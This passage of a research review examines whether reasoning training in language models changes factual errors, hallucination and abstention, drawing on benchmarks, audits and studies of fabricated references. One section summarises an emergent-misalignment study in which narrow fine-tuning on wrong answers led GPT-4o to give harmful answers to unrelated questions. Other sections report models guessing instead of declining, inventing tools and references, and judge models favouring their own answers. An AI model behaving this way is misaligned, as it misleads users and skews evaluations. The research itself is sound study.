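| Multi-step arithmetic | 98 → 97 | 73 → 68 | 98 → 94 | 73 → 69 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 36 → 36 | 38 → 38 | 36 → 37 | 38 → 35 |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | – | – | 59 → 60 | 59 → 59 |

Repairing math errors left TruthfulQA scores unchanged in both models, which is some evidence that it doesn't reduce false beliefs. It is weaker evidence about birthdays and other entity facts, which TruthfulQA hardly tests. After the repair, Llama did better on word problems but worse on multi-step arithmetic. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered that arithmetic score far more, from 73% to 38%.

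Medical repair raised Qwen's mathematics score by six points, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same medical examples raised it by five, so this apparent transfer did not depend on finding the right units. The models may simply have benefited from practice at short, orderly reasoning. Llama's mathematics score fell slightly after the same kind of repair.

Repairs often didn't carry over to other errors, even within mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues also separately repaired ten narrow types of error, such as mistakes in averaging scores after dropping the lowest. Silencing the units linked to that error raised Qwen's accuracy on such problems from 4% to 94%, but its GSM8K score was still 80% after retraining. In nine of the ten cases, the GSM8K score rose by two points or less. Each type of problem may be rare in GSM8K, so these results don't rule out some transfer between closely related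 errors.

### Replacing the first error

Correcting one error might also prevent others later in the same answer. A model that puts Darwin's birth in 1819 may go on to say that he was forty when *On the Origin of Species* came out. Sadi and colleagues tested this on 111 answers that three chat models gave to obscure factual questions. Each answer contained a false statement followed by claims that built on it. The researchers replaced the first false statement with the correct one, let the model continue, and counted the answers with later errors. As a control, they repeated the test but replaced the original false statement with a different, plausible false one.

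They made three predictions in advance:

- Inserting the correct fact would reduce later errors by at least 20 percentage points. This held: the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.
- The correct fact would work better than another false one. It did not. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the false one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
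- Where the correct fact removed all the later errors, the model would know that fact when asked about it separately. This also failed, with only one right answer in 50 such cases. Across all 111 questions, the models gave two.

The drop in later errors is therefore weak evidence that a true premise makes later claims more accurate. Replacing the false statement with any other may interrupt a chain of invented details. The researchers also chose these answers because the models had built on a false statement, so almost any new continuation might have looked better. The result could be different for facts that a model can state correctly but initially gets wrong, and the question set included very few of these.

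### When wrong answers spread

The clearest evidence that the effects of training can spread through a shared internal cause comes from making a model worse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The researchers found a direction inside the network associated with the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering the original model along this direction produced similar behaviour, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced that behaviour. Further training on a few hundred good answers largely reversed the change, even when those answers were about a different subject.

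This is much stronger evidence of a common cause than a probe alone, because changing the internal activity changed the behaviour. But the main measure was how often another model judged answers to open-ended questions misaligned, which does not test accuracy on facts or arithmetic. The training answers were also bad advice that a careless or malicious person might give. A model may learn a general character from such advice that it would not learn from an incorrect date of birth. When models learned unfamiliar facts in the experiments described earlier, the damage was mainly to facts about similar subjects.

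## Comparisons of models trained by different recipes

Comparisons of finished models are much more common than training experiments, and they are the source of a widely reported claim that reasoning models hallucinate more. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), such models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had higher hallucination rates than earlier models. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* describes OpenAI's own tests, in which o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so that result cannot show that reasoning caused the increase. Other company results suggest the opposite. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, especially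 when it reasons.

### What a pair of models can show

A paired comparison compares a reasoning model with a similar model that had no reasoning training, ideally the one its developers started from. It is usually a *confounded comparison*, meaning several things differ at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on 100,000 solved mathematics problems and also drops the examples that taught it to say "I don't know". If the new model makes up people's birthdays more often, either change could be the cause. Some models let users turn reasoning on and off, and comparing the same model in both modes removes most of these differences. But this comparison tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of the training.

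### Twelve pairs on factual questions

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve pairs of models, each a reasoning model and a comparison model, in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They used SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, and TriviaQA, which has 17,944. They sorted the reasoning models by whether they had learned to imitate long worked reasoning and then gone through reinforcement learning, or had gone through only one of these stages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the comparison model first and the reasoning model second.

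| Recipe | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
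| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-14B → DeepSeek distillation | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-32B → DeepSeek distillation | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
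| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek distillation | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA. The five trained by imitation alone had mixed results, but each model's average over the two tests fell. Taken at face value, the study contradicts the general claim for a third of its pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless cites it as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), correctly reports that the results differed by training recipe.

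The pattern is poor evidence that the recipe caused the differences between the groups. The two-stage group shares no starting model with either of the others, so the recipe's effect can't be separated from those of the developer and the starting model. One of the four successes, Qwen3-32B, compares a single model with reasoning switched off and on, so it isn't evidence about training. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with the finished chat model DeepSeek-V3 because the base version was too expensive to run. Three of the four gains on SimpleQA are a point or less, and the standard error of such a difference is about half a point.

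The controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues, described earlier, also counts against a simple rule about recipes. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning alone, and it did slightly better on healthcare exams.

A bigger problem is that Yao and colleagues measured how many questions the models got right, but not how many they got wrong. A model that starts guessing instead of declining to answer can get more questions right while making many more false statements, as GPT-5-mini did when researchers told it to guess. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 4.7 points could in principle have come with a similar rise in false statements.

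The losses are also hard to interpret, because they could have several causes. DeepMath-Zero repeated a flawed line of thought in 14.7% of its wrong responses on TriviaQA, or about 10% of all questions. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, for example, it repeated one quotation until it ran out of space and never answered. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these questions correctly, repetition would explain only about half of its 20-point drop. The rest could come from lost knowledge, worse recall or trouble with the format.

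Yao and colleagues also looked for causes. They asked each model the same question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 14.6 to 12.0 points for the larger GLM model, but grew by 4.2 points for DeepMath-Zero. Large changes to a model's weights do not seem to be the cause, since the GLM model's weights moved on average nearly 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its accuracy rose. The researchers acknowledge that they analysed only released models, and that a proper test would control the training data, the number of updates and the settings.

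### Whether reasoning models decline less

There is better evidence that reasoning training makes models answer questions they should decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information or missing details. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

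One study compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's distillation of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, which was made from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. On average, they correctly declined to answer 24% less often, and they did so less often even in mathematics and science. However, s1.1 was more accurate than the Qwen model on answerable reasoning questions.

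The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so this comparison is cleaner than most of the twelve above. But they differ in all aspects of their fine-tuning, including the examples, the style of the answers and whether the model writes out its reasoning. Both reasoning models were also trained by imitation alone, the recipe that lowered average accuracy in all five of the earlier pairs. The result may not hold for models that went through both stages.

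The Tülu 3 developers released a copy of their models after every stage of training, so the effects of each stage can be compared. Imitation and then preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers, made abstention worse. Because each copy starts from the one before, the decline can be traced to that stage, but not specifically to its reward, since the training questions also changed.

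Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, it was more accurate, but it abstained just as often on one set of altered problems and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline it.

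Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider set of models. In four of six pairs, the ordinary chat model was better at declining than at answering, and the gap between the two was larger in the reasoning models. They attribute this to reasoning fine-tuning, which is plausible, but comparing released models cannot rule out the other differences in training as the cause.

### Results on 2026 models

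*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. The reasoning models did better when asked directly whether something existed, but much worse on the other kinds of prompt. Giving a model more room to reason did not raise its hallucination rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Longer reasoning therefore seems insufficient to explain the gap, which may come from how developers trained the models or from another difference between them.

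In *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a fully specified world, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate between 4.8% and 5.0% whether reasoning was off, low, medium or high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Nearly all of that rise came from causal questions, where its rate went from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest setting.

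Reasoning looks less helpful in two studies of whether models decline when they should. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested more than 30 models on answering from flawed documents and found that extended reasoning did not help them decline selectively. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for a robot, including some instructions that no robot could sensibly follow. GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning settings.

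Two models from the same company can have very different error counts because one answers more questions, and this difference can easily outweigh any effect of reasoning. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models took a multiple-choice test on Arctic science and could decline any question. When the right answer was among the options, two ChatGPT models declined at most 0.2% of the time, while a third ChatGPT model declined 63.0% of the time. Removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only about 5 percentage points on average.

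### An audit of 58 sources

Yu and colleagues searched for a comparison that could settle whether better reasoning costs factual reliability. They picked out 34 relevant works from their collection of 312 and found another 24 through further searches. They then asked whether any of the 58 showed that one specified intervention had both effects. If Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, each compared with a control, the effect they were looking for is

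Δ*R* > *a* and Δ*F* < −*b*

where *a* and *b* are the smallest gain and loss that matter. Both measures run so that higher is better. Several requirements go with this formula:

- *One change.* A training experiment must start every copy from the same model and hold the other training choices fixed. An experiment on reasoning time must use one model and fix all the other settings.
- *The same test.* Both versions must face the same questions and the same graders.
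- *A real measure of reasoning.* Calling something a reasoning model does not count, and neither does showing that it writes more.
- *Margins set in advance.* Otherwise researchers could choose values of *a* and *b* that suit their results.
- *Enough certainty about both effects together.* The whole range of plausible values must show a gain above *a* and a loss greater than *b*.

Suppose, in the last requirement, that *a* is 2 points and *b* is 1. If training raises reasoning scores by 6 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 8, and lowers factual scores by 3 points, with a range of 0.5 to 5.5, the experiment fails because the factual loss might be only half a point, which is less than *b*. A larger test that narrowed the range for the factual loss to between 1.5 and 4.5 would pass.

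None of the 58 sources passed, even when Yu and colleagues dropped the requirements on margins and uncertainty. The problem was therefore the design of the studies and not just their statistics.

The study used the same questions and grader for both models in each of the twelve pairs, but these comparisons still can't establish whether reducing one kind of error reduces others. Except in the Qwen3-32B pair, where only the reasoning mode changes, the models differ in data, rewards and training methods all at once. The study also didn't separately measure how much each model's reasoning improved.

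In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. During training, they tested its mathematics and asked it questions that needed a tool it did not have, such as the current time in Park Forest Village. As the model got better at mathematics, it more often invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

| Requirement | Yao and colleagues | Yin and colleagues, mathematics training |
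| --- | --- | --- |
| One specified change | No | Yes, reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| Same starting model | In some pairs | Yes |
| Same questions and graders | Yes | Yes |
| Separate measure of reasoning | No | Yes, mathematics accuracy |
| Measure of factual reliability | Only the share of right answers | No, invented or misused tools |
| Margins set in advance | No | No |

Yu and colleagues treat the tool results as evidence about failures of action, not errors of fact. These overlap here, because a model that invents a clock and reads the time from it has also made a false statement about the world. Still, we can't infer from a rise in invented tools whether the model gets more birthdays wrong.

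Yin and colleagues ran another experiment that isolates the effect of reasoning unusually well. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool-use tasks with the same rewards and settings, but required only one to reason before acting.

| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
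| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This is strong evidence that reasoning before acting made the side effect worse on these tasks. The training may have taught the model that a suitable tool is always available, and reasoning may have helped it learn this more thoroughly.

Other candidates in the audit fail for different reasons. One study compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, but the prompts and sampling settings also differed, and accuracy rose overall. Another found that answers were less accurate when the reasoning before them contained a wrong fact. Those errors occurred on their own, so harder questions might have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers. Li and Ng's training experiment changed reasoning training and factual training at the same time.

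A stronger experiment on factual training appeared after the audit. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models by reinforcement learning on factual questions, rewarding correct final answers. They collected false statements, like the wrong birth year in the earlier Darwin example, from reasoning that had led to a correct answer. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question and tracked how often the model picked the falsehood as training went on. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set. Falsehoods that a model had taken back in the next sentence were learned just as well as the others. The models also became 7.23% less likely to decline questions about the rewarded falsehoods.

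This confirms that rewarding final answers can reinforce false facts. It would not pass the audit either, because it trained on factual questions and did not measure reasoning separately. The net effect on reliability is also unclear, since accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose by 3.22% on average in a longer version of the training.

Yu and colleagues stress that the sources' failure to pass their test leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that it is absent. The 58 sources would be good evidence against a trade-off if they had run well-matched experiments and found no factual loss, but none of them ran the right experiment.

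### Whether the standard is too strict

Most of these requirements are ordinary good practice for testing a claim about cause. A developer who wants to know whether to change the reward, the data or the length of training needs an experiment that separates their effects. Small models take little enough compute to train that researchers could run such an experiment now, as the studies of abstention and factual training have shown.

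The standard is less suitable for other purposes, such as choosing between two released models. Someone making that choice needs to know which model makes fewer errors on the questions they will ask, not which part of the training caused the difference. Applying the standard to each study alone also overlooks how evidence can add up across studies with different weaknesses.

The conclusion also depends heavily on what counts as factual reliability. If answering an unanswerable question counts as a loss, several results come close to passing the test for negative transfer. The s1.1 model was more accurate than the model it came from but declined to answer less often. In the hallucination tax experiment, mathematics training made models answer more unanswerable questions. Even without margins set in advance, these results are fairly convincing evidence of negative transfer to unanswerable questions.

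The evidence that entity-fact errors increase is much weaker. The closest result is probably the imitation run by Huan and colleagues, which improved mathematics but slightly lowered healthcare exam scores. That loss may reflect the imitating model's trouble with answer formats.

### The same standard for positive transfer

The audit looks only for harm. A claim that reasoning training also reduces factual errors needs a matching test, with the second condition reversed:

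Δ*R* > *a* and Δ*F* > *b*

Four of the twelve pairs pass the original version, but they fail this one for the same reasons the other eight fail the original. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 also fails this version, because GPT-5 differs from earlier models in far more than its reasoning.

The best candidate is again from Huan and colleagues, whose reinforcement-learning run used only mathematics problems but raised the healthcare exam score by 2.6 points as well as the mathematics scores. The run meets the main design requirements, unlike most of the evidence on either side. But better reasoning could have raised the healthcare score without correcting any false beliefs, and the gain is too small to support a general claim.

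Showing zero transfer requires a separate test, in which reasoning improves and the whole plausible range for Δ*F* lies between −*b* and *b*. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5's rate stayed nearly constant when the finished model reasoned for different lengths of time. This looks like zero transfer, but a training experiment could turn out differently.

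## Error rates across successive releases

Many kinds of error have become rarer with successive model releases, but at different rates. For example, new models hardly ever miscount letters, but they still make false statements about obscure subjects, though less often than before.

We cannot tell from such records which training change reduced an error rate. A new release usually differs from the last in its size, data, rewards and tools, so two error rates can fall at the same time for unrelated reasons. The records can still help check whether every kind of error has the same cause, because the rates should then have fallen roughly together.

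Even a large change in one score can mislead. According to Fortune (2023), researchers asked two OpenAI models whether 17077 is a prime number. The March version of GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Because 17077 is prime, a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. The changes in score may therefore reflect a change in the models' default answer rather than in their arithmetic.

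### Fifty findings tested again

James Zou of Stanford, who worked on that study, has since co-written a much broader one, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They used 20 newer models, both small and large, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the results by release date, then divided the line's value on 30 September 2026 by the effect size in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a finding expired if the ratio is 0.2 or less.

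One of the findings is from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If the effect is that percentage, the finding expires once the trend line reaches 11%. An error can therefore still happen after the finding about it has expired, and some models may still make it often.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
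| --- | --- | --- |
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, errors in other number bases, fabricated references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failures on two-hop questions, invented package names, hallucinations in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's own preference, model judges that favour their own answers, uneven "random" numbers |

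A model can count letters and do arithmetic in bases other than 10 by working step by step. In base 8, for example, 27 + 35 is 64, not 62. Training in reasoning plausibly explains why these errors faded, since DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly by spelling the word out. But widely cited failures are also obvious targets for developers, and discussions of them, often with the right answer, end up in later training data. By choosing famous findings, Queen and Zou may have made errors look more short-lived than they usually are.

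The errors that declined more slowly occur on questions that depend more on factual knowledge. Answering a two-hop question requires combining two facts. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *On the Origin of Species*, a model has to identify Darwin and then recall 1809. Answering questions in niche subjects requires facts that few texts mention. The slower decline fits the prediction that better calculation does not supply missing knowledge.

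Fabricated references and invented package names are similar errors, because in both cases the model names something that does not exist. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name. The finding about references expired, while the one about packages only weakened, which suggests that progress on references did not carry over fully to packages. However, the verdicts are based on how much each error rate fell in proportion to its starting level, not on the current rates. If models originally invented 5% of package names, that finding would expire only at 1%, whereas 11% would be enough for references.

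Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, compared with 17 of the other 41. With so few findings, that difference (56% against 41%) could easily be due to chance.

None of the three strengthened findings involves arithmetic slips, invalid inferences or false facts. But one of them, models' increasing preference for their own answers, affects how researchers measure such errors. Many studies use a language model to judge answers, and a judge with this preference could make its developer's models look better than they are.

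Within 15 months of publication, most of the 50 findings had expired or weakened substantially. Published comparisons often use models that are already about that old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analysed 1,845 publications and found that the median model was 474 days (15.6 months) old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The results of such a paper can be accurate for the model tested but a poor guide to current models.

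Tests also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular tests of factual accuracy for outdated answers. If a test's answer key is old, a newer model can lose marks for giving the current answer, which makes its error rate look too high.

### Fabricated references per answer and in total

Queen and Zou sent the 2023 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a reference. Turner reads their results as showing that the leading models' fabrication rates are at or near zero. The prompts were requests for short literature reviews. Slightly older models did much worse on the harder questions in HalluHard, although search removed most of their bad references.

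Changing the wording of a request can also replace one kind of error with another. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) tested four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, on 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under strict citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written from freer prompts more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, but it shows why fewer fabricated references alone would not prove that a system had become more reliable.

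Meanwhile, invented references have become more common in scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, such as web pages, and corrected titles that their software had misread. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that remained unmatched.

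Some real works still fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues did not count every unmatched reference as invented. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. They treated that earlier share as the normal level of error and attributed the later excess to language models. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
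| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. They consider this conservative because it includes only titles that do not exist. It would not include a real paper cited for a claim that does not appear in it.

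The evidence that language models caused most of the rise is indirect but fairly strong. Research areas with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more such signs. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. One would expect this pattern if many authors accept a model's suggestions and miss an occasional fake.

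The exact number is much less certain. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a 2026 study in the *Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central, or one in 24,000. That study counted the cases its researchers identified, whereas Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is an estimated statistical excess for a single recent month. Even so, the gap between the two figures is large enough to make any precise total doubtful.

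A falling rate per answer and a rising total are compatible. The number of invented references that reach print is

*N* × *f* × *m*

where *N* is the number of references that models suggest to authors, *f* is the share of those that are invented, and *m* is the share of invented ones that authors fail to remove. Suppose *N* grows from 1 million to 10 million while *f* falls from 20% to 4%, and *m* stays at 10%. The total doubles, from 20,000 to 40,000, even though the models have become five times as reliable. If authors also check less carefully because they trust the newer models, and *m* rises to 20%, the total reaches 80,000.

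The same reasoning applies to the share of all published references that are invented. If nobody removed invented references before publication, a share of 0.39% could mean that 7.8% of references came from models that invent one in twenty, or that 19.5% came from models that invent one in fifty. The audit therefore cannot show whether the models got better or worse.

The two studies also cover different periods. The audit's data ends in August 2025, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, so the total could have fallen since then, though court filings give some reason to doubt it. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and describe an accelerating rise among both lawyers and people representing themselves.

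### How often models guess

Much of the concern that newer models hallucinate more came from PersonQA, OpenAI's test of factual questions about people. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report that accompanied their release, gave these results:

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

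The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on questions about people, but it also answered more of them correctly. OpenAI attributed both results to o3 making more claims overall. If every response that was neither correct nor hallucinated was a refusal, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% of the questions it did not get right (16 out of 53), and o3 to 80% (33 out of 41). In that case, o3 was much less likely than o1 to refuse when it could not answer correctly.

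OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published later that year, reported that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3, with web search and on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. Both the questions and the access to search differed from the PersonQA tests, so this result does not continue that series.

AA-Omniscience, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a better record because it covers many developers and measures accuracy and guessing separately. Jackson and colleagues define its hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

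When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's 39%, so it must have answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was therefore at least 80%, even allowing for rounding.

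In October 2026 the firm launched version 1.1, which lowers most models' scores by leaving out questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Even so, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has a net score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. At the next two effort settings down, its accuracy is 78% and 77%.

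Subtracting 67 from 79 gives 12% wrong answers, which leaves 9% that the model declined or answered partly correctly. Its hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The table compares this rate with those of other recent models.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% (calculated) |
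| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October report on Gemini 4 Carbon, published the month version 1.1 launched. The other figures are for version 1.1.

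All the large models in the table can solve mathematics problems far harder than those in most of the training experiments, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2 both in accuracy on AA-Omniscience and on a set of research-level physics problems, but it still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the firm's overall index of ability, but Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate is more than four times as high.

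A model's skill at hard problems and its tendency to decline questions seem to depend on different things. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, guesses less often than most of the leading models, presumably because it declines most questions it can't answer correctly. Developers' training choices could explain these differences, as the theory about incentives would predict, but the companies' models also differ in many other ways.

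A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers, because the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12% of the questions wrong. A model that answered half the questions correctly would need a hallucination rate of 24% or less to get as few wrong.

Progress over the past year has been uneven too. The rate fell from at least 80% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only from 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The change in benchmark version probably explains little of these drops, because questions that nearly every model gets right contribute few non-correct responses.

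Two OpenAI releases from September 2026 show that hallucinations can fall with or without other improvements. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the overall index, but LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a significant drop in hallucinations. Later that month, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new model gained 12 points on a test of work in a computer terminal and 5 points on a difficult academic exam. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 8 points, and its hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

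If GPT-6 Sol had answered half the questions correctly, these changes would have cut its wrong answers from 30% of all questions to about 23%. Several kinds of error fell together in that release, which is consistent with positive transfer but also with OpenAI having improved each skill separately.

### Errors that models repeat

A model's remaining errors may also become harder to detect as it improves. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. An example is always naming aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium.

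One study compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, in which the wrong answer changes when the question is asked again. Self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or increased slightly. Because the larger models made fewer errors overall, self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

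This comparison is between models of different sizes, all from 2024, not between successive releases. Larger models may also vary their answers less in general. An error that a small model makes in 14 of 16 answers counts as inconsistent, and the same error counts as self-consistent if a larger model makes it in all 16. Some of the apparent persistence could therefore come from old errors moving from the inconsistent category to the self-consistent one.

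A common safeguard is to decline to answer when two answers disagree, as GPT-5 did in the test described earlier, but this cannot catch self-consistent errors, which the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues tested a more refined version that measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. On science questions, it detected Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but scored only 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. Because right answers sometimes vary a little and self-consistent errors never do, the method rates the errors as less likely to be wrong.

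A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Of the 952 science questions on which Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on 151 (16%). Even Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, made the same error on only 29%. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions on the web cause some of these errors. Those misconceptions are probably not the main cause, because models trained on largely the same web data would then share more errors.

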